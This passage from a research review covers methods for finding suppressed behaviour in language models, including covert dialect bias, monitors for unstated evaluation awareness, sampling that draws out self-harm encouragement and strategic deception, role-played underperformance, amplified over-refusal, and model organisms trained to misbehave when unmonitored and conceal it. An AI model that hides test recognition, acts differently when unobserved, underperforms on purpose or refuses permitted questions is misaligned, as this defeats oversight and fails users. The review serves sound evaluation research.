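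Additional tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately corrupted text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not fully explain the results. But the pairs differ in more than grammar. In examples from the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), "Why you trippin" becomes "Why are you overreacting?" and the n-word becomes "guy". Tests of single features, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", partly address this concern, because each feature raised the stereotype score by itself.

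### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues applied the same scoring to 84 occupations. Those most associated with SAE, such as professor and economist, mostly require a degree, while those most associated with AAE included cook and guard. Across the models, a stronger association with AAE predicted lower occupational prestige, but for GPT-3.5 the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. GPT-4 could not be tested because its interface did not provide enough probabilities. The prestige result therefore comes mainly from models without preference training.

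In two further experiments, the only evidence in a hypothetical trial was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with "acquitted" or "convicted". In the other, the defendant was a murderer and the model had to choose between "life" and "death".

| Models | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
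| All tested | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Hofmann and colleagues computed these percentages by dividing each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a statement, then counting the word with the larger ratio as the decision. The percentages are therefore not the rates at which the models would write each verdict. If a statement lowers the probability of "acquitted" from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises that of "convicted" from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratios are 0.94 and 1.5, so the case counts as a conviction, although the model would write "acquitted" 85% of the time. Dividing removes the model's general preference for one word, which makes the effect of dialect easier to see, but that preference is needed to predict what the model would write.

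### Overt and covert bias after preference training

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They measured the strength of a stereotype as the average score of the adjectives that people chose in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives. They also measured how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

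| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the overt changes were statistically significant. (The published article omits the minus sign from the first overt favourability figure, but the reported test statistic fits the preprint's negative value.) Based on the variation between prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in covert strength is about −0.03 to 0.10, so a large reduction is unlikely.

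Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place at a deeper level. The score supports a narrower conclusion, because any reduction that applies equally to both versions of a tweet cancels, as it does in a prompt contrast. An unchanged score therefore shows that training did not correct the difference between the dialects, but it does not show how likely the model still is to call anyone lazy. This fits one of the paper's explanations, that common preference datasets contain no examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally.

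The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did not control for what else changed between them, because both were finished products. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves, applying three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and one of these to Mistral 7B, and scored the models before and after. The overt associations changed more readily than the covert ones, whose overall pattern remained. With one method, Llama 3's covert scores rose by an average of 0.175 with a standard deviation of 0.031, so nearly every adjective moved by a similar amount. Its overt scores fell by an average of 0.365 with a standard deviation of 0.232. The covert pattern stayed largely intact even when the preference data was translated into AAE.

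However, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues used relatively light training, which adjusted only a small set of added weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, had a flatter pattern but associated almost every adjective with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. It could also mean that the chat model more often continues AAE text with something other than a listed adjective, which would lower all the scores together.

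### Controls on newer models

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to ten open-weight models and to housing decisions. They compared 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. On average, negative adjectives scored 0.154 for AAE and 0.123 for Pidgin, so the models gave these adjectives roughly 17% more probability after AAE than after SAE, and 13% more after Pidgin. The score for Nigerian Standard English was −0.167, so negative adjectives were less probable after it than after SAE.

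Abdullah and Orji's controls show that the procedure easily produces nonzero scores. Scores for the dialect texts were only 3% to 51% larger than scores for trivial contrasts, such as a person who likes red versus a person who likes blue. They therefore rely less on the size of the scores than on their pattern, such as the association of Pidgin with "corrupt" and "foreign" across models from different countries.

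Opposite words also rose together. As descriptions of a potential roommate who spoke Pidgin, "loud" scored 0.349 and "quiet" 0.327. Together, these scores suggest that Pidgin made the models more likely to use adjectives of either kind, though "loud" scored alone would have looked like a stereotype. Unfamiliarity may contribute, since AAE and Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the other two varieties. This difficulty correlated at 0.92 with the negative-adjective scores, although across only four varieties. Abdullah and Orji did not compare base and chat models, so their results do not show what post-training changed.

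In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as politeness. The models rated the AAE versions less favourably, and the gap generally grew when both versions appeared in the same prompt, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in these paired prompts often widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that overt bias is weaker, but the results may not conflict, because their prompts named a dialect rather than a race and had the models rate the tweet rather than its author.

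They also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. This reduced the gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it when the model rated them side by side.

### Word associations and the meaning of "black"

Another way to look for covert bias is to have the model pair words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested eight chat models this way. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. On one of them, it correctly answered that it lacked enough information for 98% of the ambiguous questions. But when the researchers asked it to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it matched all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black". Across the eight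 models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 topics. Bias was weaker when the models made decisions about people, such as which candidate to recommend for which job.

These tests count generated answers instead of comparing probabilities, so they detect only associations strong enough to appear in the output. They also don't include base models. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) added them. In Llama 3 70B, agreement with explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the chat model, though the 49.6% may partly reflect a base model's difficulty answering questions. On word-pairing tests, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

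Most of this result depended on the word "black". When Sun and colleagues used names associated with Black and white people, the chat model's figure fell to 38.5%, below the 50% that an unbiased model would score. When they specified that the words were colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. They argue that post-training made the model less likely to interpret "black" as a race, so its safeguards did not apply. The test may instead have mainly measured ordinary associations with the colour. An experiment on the smaller Llama 3 8B supports a mixture of the two explanations. When they inserted internal states from a context about race, the figure fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, still above 50%.

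*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a similar long debate over whether the human test that inspired these experiments measures individual prejudice or associations learned from the environment. The paper's main finding is that reasoning before answering selectively reduces the bias. This limits what next-word scores can predict, because they measure what a model would say immediately and many current models reason first.

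### Evaluation awareness that a model does not state

Researchers have also used scoring to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually measure it by having a second model search the first model's written reasoning for statements such as "this may be a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them unprompted at a lower rate (2.3%, compared with 11.0%).

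*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that scores fixed words instead of waiting for the model to write them. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the monitor appends "The user might be testing" and multiplies the probabilities of the appended tokens to get the probability that the model would write exactly those words next. The developer tested the monitor on two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 32B, using safety-test prompts and ordinary user conversations.

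The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing. For Kimi, the monitor reached 0.79 with one sampled reply per prompt, while counting explicit mentions of testing reached 0.75 with 100. Scoring "This is clearly a test" before any reasoning began gave 0.83. Whether a reply mentioned testing explained 0.4% of the variation in its score, while whether its prompt ever led to such a reply explained 24.9%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* concludes that the probability of mentioning a test depends mainly on the prompt rather than on the reasoning that follows.

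Here scoring detects a tendency that sampling would usually miss, but the inputs are not matched pairs. Safety-test prompts and ordinary conversations differ in topic and style, so part of the score may reflect those differences. The score also depends on the chosen sentence. Only 13.3% of Kimi's test-related sentences began with "The user might be testing", so the monitor measures a small part of the probability of expressing the idea. One commenter suggested subtracting the score of a sentence such as "I am in deployment". The developer had tried this for a few hours without success, because models rarely say they are in ordinary use.

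Another commenter objected that AUROC does not show how often an alarm would be correct. A monitor with an AUROC near 0.79 might flag 70% of tests and 25% of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in a hundred were a test, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. A third commenter asked whether the method would work on a model with no tendency to mention tests. The developer replied that recognition only has to make the sentence more probable, and the model does not have to write it.

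Training against such sentences could still weaken the method. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning and to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised one. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal states. None of their techniques worked reliably, including one that estimated the probability of evaluation-related words from the middle layers. They did not test scoring whole sentences in the output. If their training made such sentences rarer everywhere, a monitor with a fixed threshold could stop raising alarms.

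Even an accurate score would not show that recognising a test changes what the model does. Adding statements about testing to Kimi's reasoning made it refuse more often, but Donnelly and colleagues cite work on other open-weight models in which adding or removing such statements had little effect on the answers. Conversely, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score as safer without any mention of being tested.

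## Sampling from combined distributions to bring out rare behaviour

Sampling from a combined distribution produces whole replies, so a researcher can read examples of a rare behaviour. Scoring fixed words detects only what the researcher thought to look for. Two 2026 studies sample this way by contrasting prompts within one model. Skapars and Manino use tilting to search for behaviours chat models seldom show, and Dong and colleagues use amplification to make models follow instructions they tend to resist.

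### An audit that uses tilting

Skapars and Manino built their method on BLOOM, an automated auditing tool. A developer gives BLOOM a short description of a behaviour. A language model called the auditor then invents scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and rates the transcript from 0 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour. The rating is lower if the user's messages told the target to misbehave. BLOOM draws the target's replies by ordinary sampling, so it can easily miss uncommon behaviour.

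BLOOM-WILT makes two changes. The auditor revises its conversational strategy after each attempt, using the ratings of earlier attempts, and a step called LogitTilt samples the target's replies from a tilted distribution. LogitTilt combines two runs, and only the second includes the prompt that asks for the behaviour, so that prompt never appears in the transcript.

The study tested four open chat models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B) on eight behaviours, using 100 scenarios per behaviour and three user messages per scenario. Seven behaviours were undesirable, such as political bias, strategic deception and dangerous medical advice. The eighth, bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation, was a harmless control.

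The baseline was ordinary BLOOM with eight attempts per scenario. Tilting had five, which took about the same computing time. Skapars and Manino kept one transcript per scenario, favouring high ratings while trying to keep the average token probability at or above the baseline's. They always measured this probability without the behaviour prompt, to check that the replies were plausible for the unmodified model.

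Their main example was encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B.

| Method | Behaviour score | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, one attempt | 23.5% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary sampling, eight attempts | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Revised user strategy | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| Tilting | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both changes | 100.0% | 56.0% |

The behaviour score is the average rating converted to a percentage, so 51% does not mean that half of the replies encouraged self-harm. A model that always behaves well scores about 10%, because the lowest rating is 1.

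The result did not depend much on the judge or on the sharpening that tilting causes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same transcripts, tilting scored 96.0% and the baseline scored 44.3%. After a correction for sharpening, tilting still scored 97.6%, and the average token probability was 51.6%, almost the same as in ordinary sampling.

A normal average probability shows that the replies consist mostly of words the model would ordinarily choose, but the model may still rarely choose the token that leads to the behaviour. Suppose 99 tokens of a reply each have a probability of 0.4 and one decisive token has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean is still 0.38, even though it is more sensitive to unlikely tokens than the ordinary average.

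The behaviour prompt could produce the behaviour without tilting. Sampling under that prompt alone scored 99.0%, but the average token probability without the prompt was only 41.1%. Tilting was therefore mainly useful for finding versions of the behaviour that were also plausible without the prompt.

Skapars and Manino also tried other sources for the second distribution. A copy of Qwen3.5-4B altered to weaken its refusals gave a score of 58.8%, and a smaller model from the same family gave 68.1%. They did not test amplification between the target's own two prompts. The nearest variant added the difference between two runs of the smaller model to the target's distribution. It scored 22.0%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts.

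### How many ordinary samples it takes

If tilting finds behaviour that the model already has, ordinary sampling should eventually find it too. Skapars and Manino tested this for political bias, encouragement of self-harm and strategic deception in both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used a single user message for each of 100 scenarios and drew one tilted reply per message. They then drew ordinary replies to the same messages until the best score in each scenario, averaged over the scenarios, was as high as the average score of the tilted replies.

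Ordinary sampling also produced the behaviours in all six combinations, after between 11 and 898 draws per scenario (median 48.5). The behaviours were rare but could be sampled without any intervention, as the sampling test for suppression requires. The draw counts are also low enough that the result isn't explained merely by softmax giving every reply some probability. However, the study included no base models and no model that never learned the behaviours, so it can't show that post-training made them rare.

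The number of draws needed also doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs, because a few scenarios where it is rare can greatly increase that number. Suppose a harmless quirk appears in one reply in 10 in 90 of 100 scenarios, and in one reply in 1,000 in the other ten. It appears in 9% of replies on average, but an auditor would need about 690 draws per scenario to see it in 95% of scenarios.

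Tilted scores were a poor guide to how many ordinary draws it took to match the tilted replies. In Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the score for political bias by 48 points and for encouraging self-harm by 44, but matching the tilted replies took 63 draws for political bias and 898 for encouraging self-harm. Scores from ordinary sampling were no better as a guide. Political bias scored 28% in Qwen3.5-4B and 27% in Gemma-4-E4B before tilting, but matching the tilted replies took 63 draws in Qwen3.5-4B and 491 in Gemma-4-E4B.

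The high-scoring replies that ordinary sampling found differed from the tilted ones. They were no more probable under the tilted distribution than ordinary replies drawn earlier, so tilting had favoured only some forms of the behaviour. A developer who trained a model only on the tilted examples could miss the forms that users would encounter.

### The goblin control and the model that resisted

BLOOM-WILT scored higher than ordinary sampling in 30 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours. The gain varied greatly between models.

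| Model | Average of eight behaviours, ordinary | Average, BLOOM-WILT | Goblins, ordinary | Goblins, BLOOM-WILT | Tilting strength for goblins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.0% | 94.5% | 11.4% | 86.2% | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 64.2% | 93.6% | 13.0% | 85.0% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.4% | 95.5% | 11.9% | 96.1% | 3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 51.7% | 54.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 1 |

Goblins were the hardest behaviour to elicit by ordinary sampling, scoring close to the bottom of the scale in every model. Tilting made them prominent in three of the four. The goblin habit came from ChatGPT's training, and nothing suggests that the developers of these other models trained against it. A large rise under tilting is therefore not evidence that training suppressed a behaviour, because unsuppressed behaviours can rise just as much.

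The control also shows that tilting brings out the behaviour the prompt describes, not misbehaviour in general. When the auditor rated the goblin transcripts for the seven undesirable behaviours, most scores stayed near 10%, although reinforcing delusions reached 31.5% and deception 22.5%. The six combinations in the sampling check did not include goblins, so it is unknown how often these models would mention them unprompted. Models whose hidden behaviour is already known make it easier to judge whether the prompt reveals such a behaviour or creates it.

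Both settings without a gain involved Gemma-4-E4B, whose average rose by only about 2 points. No method scored above 50% for encouragement of self-harm in this model, possibly because it sometimes refused even under the behaviour prompt. Refusal is a less convincing explanation for its low goblin score, since that request is harmless. Skapars and Manino suggest that Gemma-4-E4B may be harder to steer or less varied in what it writes.

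The limit on tilting strength probably contributed as well. For each model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino used the strongest setting that kept token probabilities close to the baseline's in a trial run. For the goblin behaviour, that strength was 1 in Gemma-4-E4B and 3 or 4 in the other models, and tilting at low strength does little to raise the probability of tokens that are rare under the default prompt. Even with this limit, BLOOM-WILT found several transcripts with the maximum rating in every setting. A low average in Gemma-4-E4B is therefore weak evidence that training had removed the behaviour.

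### Amplifying an instruction

Dong and colleagues tested amplification on five chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their clearest case of resistance comes from role-play. They told each model to act as a student who is weak at mathematics and, for comparison, as a strong student, then gave it problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. A model that plays the weak student should get many wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each amplification strength, a.

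| Model | Weak, a = 0 | Weak, a = 1 | Weak, a = 2 | Strong, a = 0 | Strong, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

Without amplification, the instruction to be weak barely affected the three Qwen models. Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 11% at an amplification strength of 2. The unamplified prompt had already shifted the model's probabilities toward wrong answers, but not far enough to change many of its answers.

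Some of the fall could come from general damage to the output. Damage seems to explain only a minor part, since Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 75.5% of the questions correctly as the strong student at the same strength. That comparison is only a partial control, because amplifying a different prompt may do a different amount of damage. A low score also doesn't show that the model imitated a weak student well. A real student would probably make characteristic mistakes on some problems and solve others, and the percentage of correct answers can't distinguish this from failure on nearly everything.

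Amplification also helped models follow instructions that did not conflict with being helpful. On a test of precise formatting rules, an amplification strength of 1 improved strict accuracy in all five models, by 8.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by between 1 and 3 points for the others. These gains average 3.1 points, although Dong and colleagues give an average of 5.2 in their text. At a strength of 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

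The side effects are clearest on a test in which the system prompt restricts the model's role to one subject, such as medicine. The model should answer questions on that subject and refuse all others.

| Model | Questions within the role answered, a = 0 | Same, a = 2 | Other questions refused, a = 0 | Same, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 25.1% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% | 75.0% | 33.1% | 59.2% |
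| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% | 73.1% | 51.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 43.9% | 17.9% | 80.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 77.2% |

Dong and colleagues' figures show that every model answered questions within its role less often, and Llama-3.1-8B ended up refusing more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. Their text, however, says that the rate of answering stayed stable or even increased. Much of the apparent gain in obedience was therefore a general rise in refusals. Amplification strengthened the effect of the instruction to refuse without fully preserving its exception for the permitted subject.

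Their description does fit the variant mentioned earlier, whose default prompt describes an assistant that answers everything. With this more specific contrast at a strength of 3, Llama-3.1-8B avoided over-refusal, answering 96.2% of the questions within its role while refusing 62.8% of ordinary questions outside it. But it refused only 4.8% of outside questions written to trick it, compared with 30.4% under the usual contrast at a strength of 2.

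### Whether strength measures training pressure

Dong and colleagues found that the best strength was usually between 0.5 and 1 for formatting rules, and between 1 and 2 for tasks such as refusing to help or feigning incompetence. This is their evidence that tasks that conflict with the assistant role need more amplification. If they are right, the strength needed to bring out a behaviour could be used to gauge how hard training had pushed against it.

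Strong amplification can make the text incoherent. This lowers formatting scores, but it counts as success in the weak-student test because it reduces the number of correct answers. The best amplification strength will therefore tend to be higher for the weak student, even if training suppressed both behaviours equally.

The restricted-role test does penalise excessive amplification, because its overall score combines how often a model answers questions within its role with how often it refuses questions outside it. By this score, the best of the three main settings was 0 (no amplification) for Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 (the highest) for the other three models, although the instruction and the apparent conflict were the same for all five. Differences in training might explain some of the variation, but Qwen-2.5-7B did best without amplification mainly because it already refused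 nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Dong and colleagues phrased the formatting rules in five ways for the same Qwen-2.5-7B model, amplification at a strength of 1 improved strict accuracy by between 1.2 and 11.6 points.

The arithmetic explains why. For a choice between two kinds of reply, the strength needed to make them equally likely is

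a = −(log-odds of the behaviour under the target prompt) / (change in log-odds caused by the prompt)

Training pressure and the base model's original tendencies can both affect the numerator of this fraction. The denominator depends on how forcefully the prompt describes the behaviour. In the earlier goblin example with a penalty under both prompts, the goblin prompt multiplied the odds by 16, and even odds required a strength of 3.1. If a blander prompt multiplied the odds by only 4, the required strength would be 7.2, even with the same training.

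Skapars and Manino tilted Llama-3.2-3B with a strength of 4 for goblins and 2 for encouragement of self-harm. These strengths reflect how much tilting each behaviour allowed before token probabilities left the normal range. Reading them as training pressure would wrongly suggest that the developer had worked harder to suppress goblins than encouragement of self-harm.

The association Dong and colleagues report may still be real, since strong training against a behaviour would, all else being equal, raise the contrast strength needed to elicit it. Testing this would require running the same prompts on a base model and its chat model, then comparing the strengths at which each reaches a fixed target, such as even odds of the behaviour, instead of the strengths that give the best benchmark score.

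### Other contrasts between prompts

PromptCD, by Bi and colleagues, contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it, and applies a relative plausibility floor under the encouraging prompt. They tested it on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly to improve behaviour. On a benchmark of adversarial requests, the share of safe responses rose from 40.6% to 96.7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 17.6% to 76.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Prompt contrast can therefore strengthen a trained behaviour as well as bring out one that training discouraged, depending on what the prompts describe.

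It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the contrast, because the safety comparison did not include a model with only the encouraging prompt. The tests of whether models follow a supplied text did include ordinary prompts as baselines. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, agreement with the text on one dataset was 43.4% with no special prompt, 74.6% with the better of two ordinary prompts and 76.0% with PromptCD, so prompting could account for nearly all of the gain. In Mistral-7B the corresponding figures were 46.2%, 73.4% and 86.2%, so the contrast could account for more of the gain.

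*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) amplified the difference between a model's outputs after two contrasting reasoning paths, and compared a base model with a version adapted to a particular domain. Its main finding was that the model refused by default to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience, but readily wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a certain persona. This weakness appeared without amplification, so changing the prompt would have been enough to find it.

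*SyRuP* (2026) uses two signals to choose among tokens that the model already ranks highly. One is the difference between a system prompt and a neutral prompt, and the other comes from a component trained to estimate how well each candidate token follows the system prompt. Contrasts at the output level can also change how often models refuse, and this effect differs markedly between model families.

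### From examples to probabilities

Neither tilting nor amplification tells a developer how often a behaviour will occur. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, can recover this from samples of a steered model by correcting for the steering:

estimated probability = average over steered replies of h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

h(y) is 1 if reply y shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, p(y) is the reply's probability under the ordinary model, and q(y) is its probability under the steered one. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and steering raises this to 1 in 2 without changing the relative likelihood of different goblin replies. Each goblin reply then has a weight p(y)/q(y) of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 500 steered replies, about 250 would mention goblins, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.002/500, or 0.001, which matches the true rate. With 500 ordinary replies,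 a tester would have a 61% chance of seeing no goblins.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this technique to harmful replies from five chat models, which they steered by adding a vector to the models' internal states. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is a product over every token, so it can become very large. If the steered model made each of 200 tokens 10% less likely than the ordinary model does, the reply's weight would be about 1.4 billion, and a few such replies would dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore kept the two models close by mixing the steered distribution with the ordinary one and by steering only the start of a reply.

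The estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary replies to each of 313 harmful requests, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The direct counts also show how much testing one reply per request can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

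An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The much lower total for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than this, at least on that model's replies, but false positives could still account for part of the totals.

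The probability of a rare reply also depends heavily on how the user words the request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to get past the safeguards, and found that the estimated probability could shift by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion, which is too rare to confirm by counting, to 1.5 in 1,000, which is well within the range that the direct counts can check. So a behaviour can look absent under one wording and be fairly easy to find under another with the same meaning.

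Tilted samples could in principle be used in the same way, since the program computes the tilted probability of every token it draws. BLOOM-WILT as it stands would not give a reliable estimate. Its plausibility floor gives some possible replies a probability of zero, so the average would leave them out, and keeping only the best transcript from each scenario would bias the result upwards. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to build the steered model, and leave to future work a version that needs only token probabilities.

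### The need for token probabilities

Access limits all of these methods. Tilting and amplification require the model's next-token distribution at every step, and the method of Angell and colleagues also requires the weights. Open-weight models provide both, but many commercial services return only text, so outside researchers have largely not tested the leading closed models with prompt contrast. The developers of those models have the access to do so. The largest models in the two central studies have 32 billion parameters, and Skapars and Manino tested none above about 4 billion, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to much larger models.

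*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, which estimates the probability of extreme replies with only text access to the model. It varies the prompt instead of the reply. The method turns random numbers into strings of tokens and sends these to the target model as prompts. It then concentrates step by step on the prompts that produce more extreme replies, while keeping track of how rare such prompts are. With as few as 200 queries, it estimated the probability of excessively long replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

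These probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use. RareTrap examines only the model's most likely reply to each prompt, so it can't detect the rare replies to ordinary prompts that tilting is designed to find.

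## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

The main objection to prompt contrast is that its results may all come from the model playing the part the prompt asks for, without revealing anything that training suppressed. For example, almost any model that follows instructions will talk about goblins if a prompt tells it to love them. Researchers can test this objection on models whose hidden behaviour they already know because they planted it themselves.

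### The role-play objection

Chat models are pretrained on writing by and about nearly every kind of character, and post-training teaches them to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character. A target prompt therefore makes the behaviour it describes more likely in almost any capable chat model. Amplification and tilting both build on the distribution under that prompt, so they will often produce the behaviour too. If they do so whether or not training suppressed the behaviour, its appearance is not evidence of suppression.

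The size of the problem depends on how often a test succeeds on models that never had the behaviour. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of models with a suppressed behaviour and on 90% of models that never had it. A success then multiplies the odds of suppression by 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If the test succeeded on only 5% of the models without the behaviour, a success would multiply the odds by 19.

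The objection is to the claim that the model had a tendency of its own and training made it rare. Role-play shows only that the behaviour is available in the model's weights. If that were enough, almost anything a model can imitate would count as suppressed, including habits that no developer trained against.

An experimenter can score the finished reply under the default prompt to see whether the model might have written it without being asked to play a part. This catches crude role-play, but the average score can look normal even when one token is very unlikely. Ordinary sampling is a better check because no prompt asks for the behaviour. When Skapars and Manino drew enough ordinary samples, they also found the behaviours they checked, so the behaviour prompt had not created them. Those behaviours could, however, have been just as rare before post-training.

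Harmless controls show how much a prompt can do by itself. Tilting made goblins appear even where nothing suggested that training had suppressed them, which favours the objection. A rise would suggest suppression only if it were larger than the rise in harmless behaviours that start out equally rare, under similarly strong prompts.

The remaining option is to compare models known to have a behaviour with models known to lack it. Models trained on filtered data can serve as the ones that lack it. Most experiments instead use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

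### Models with and without a hidden behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested the objection almost directly in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review the replies. One copy endorsed users' faulty reasoning, for example, and another stopped long tasks partway through. Each copy had a control trained on the same prompts, but always with good replies.

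They then tried ten ways of drawing out the misbehaviour without that system prompt. In five, they wrote the start of the model's reply, and in the other five they asked the model to play a character other than the assistant. A judge model read 100 replies from each model for each method. The trained copies and their controls showed the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor could not use it to tell which kind of model had produced it.

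Kane and colleagues did not contrast logits, and doing so might reveal differences that replies alone don't show. But with prompts like these, both kinds of model reach the distributions being contrasted equally easily, so researchers would need separate evidence that the contrast can tell the two kinds of model apart.

A small amount of retraining did distinguish the copies with hidden misbehaviours from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 blatant examples of a misbehaviour, without the triggering system prompt, and updated only a random fraction of the parameters. When they updated 5%, every copy with the hidden misbehaviour showed it more strongly than its control after training. They also trained each of the five copies on examples of all five misbehaviours. Four copies recovered nearly all of their own misbehaviour and much less of the others. The exception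 was the copy trained to stop tasks early, a misbehaviour that all five copies struggled to learn this way.

Training on examples can create a behaviour, as a prompt can, so a similar objection applies to this method. When all the parameters can change, models learn the behaviour whether or not they already had it, and when too few can change, neither kind of model learns it. The method works between these extremes, where training is strong enough to bring out an existing behaviour but too weak to teach a new one. An experimenter could apply the same idea to prompt contrast by lowering its strength until control models stopped showing the behaviour, then checking whether the model under test still showed it. The existing studies did not choose their strengths this way.

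### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, need a particular context. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. There are four versions for each behaviour because the researchers combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

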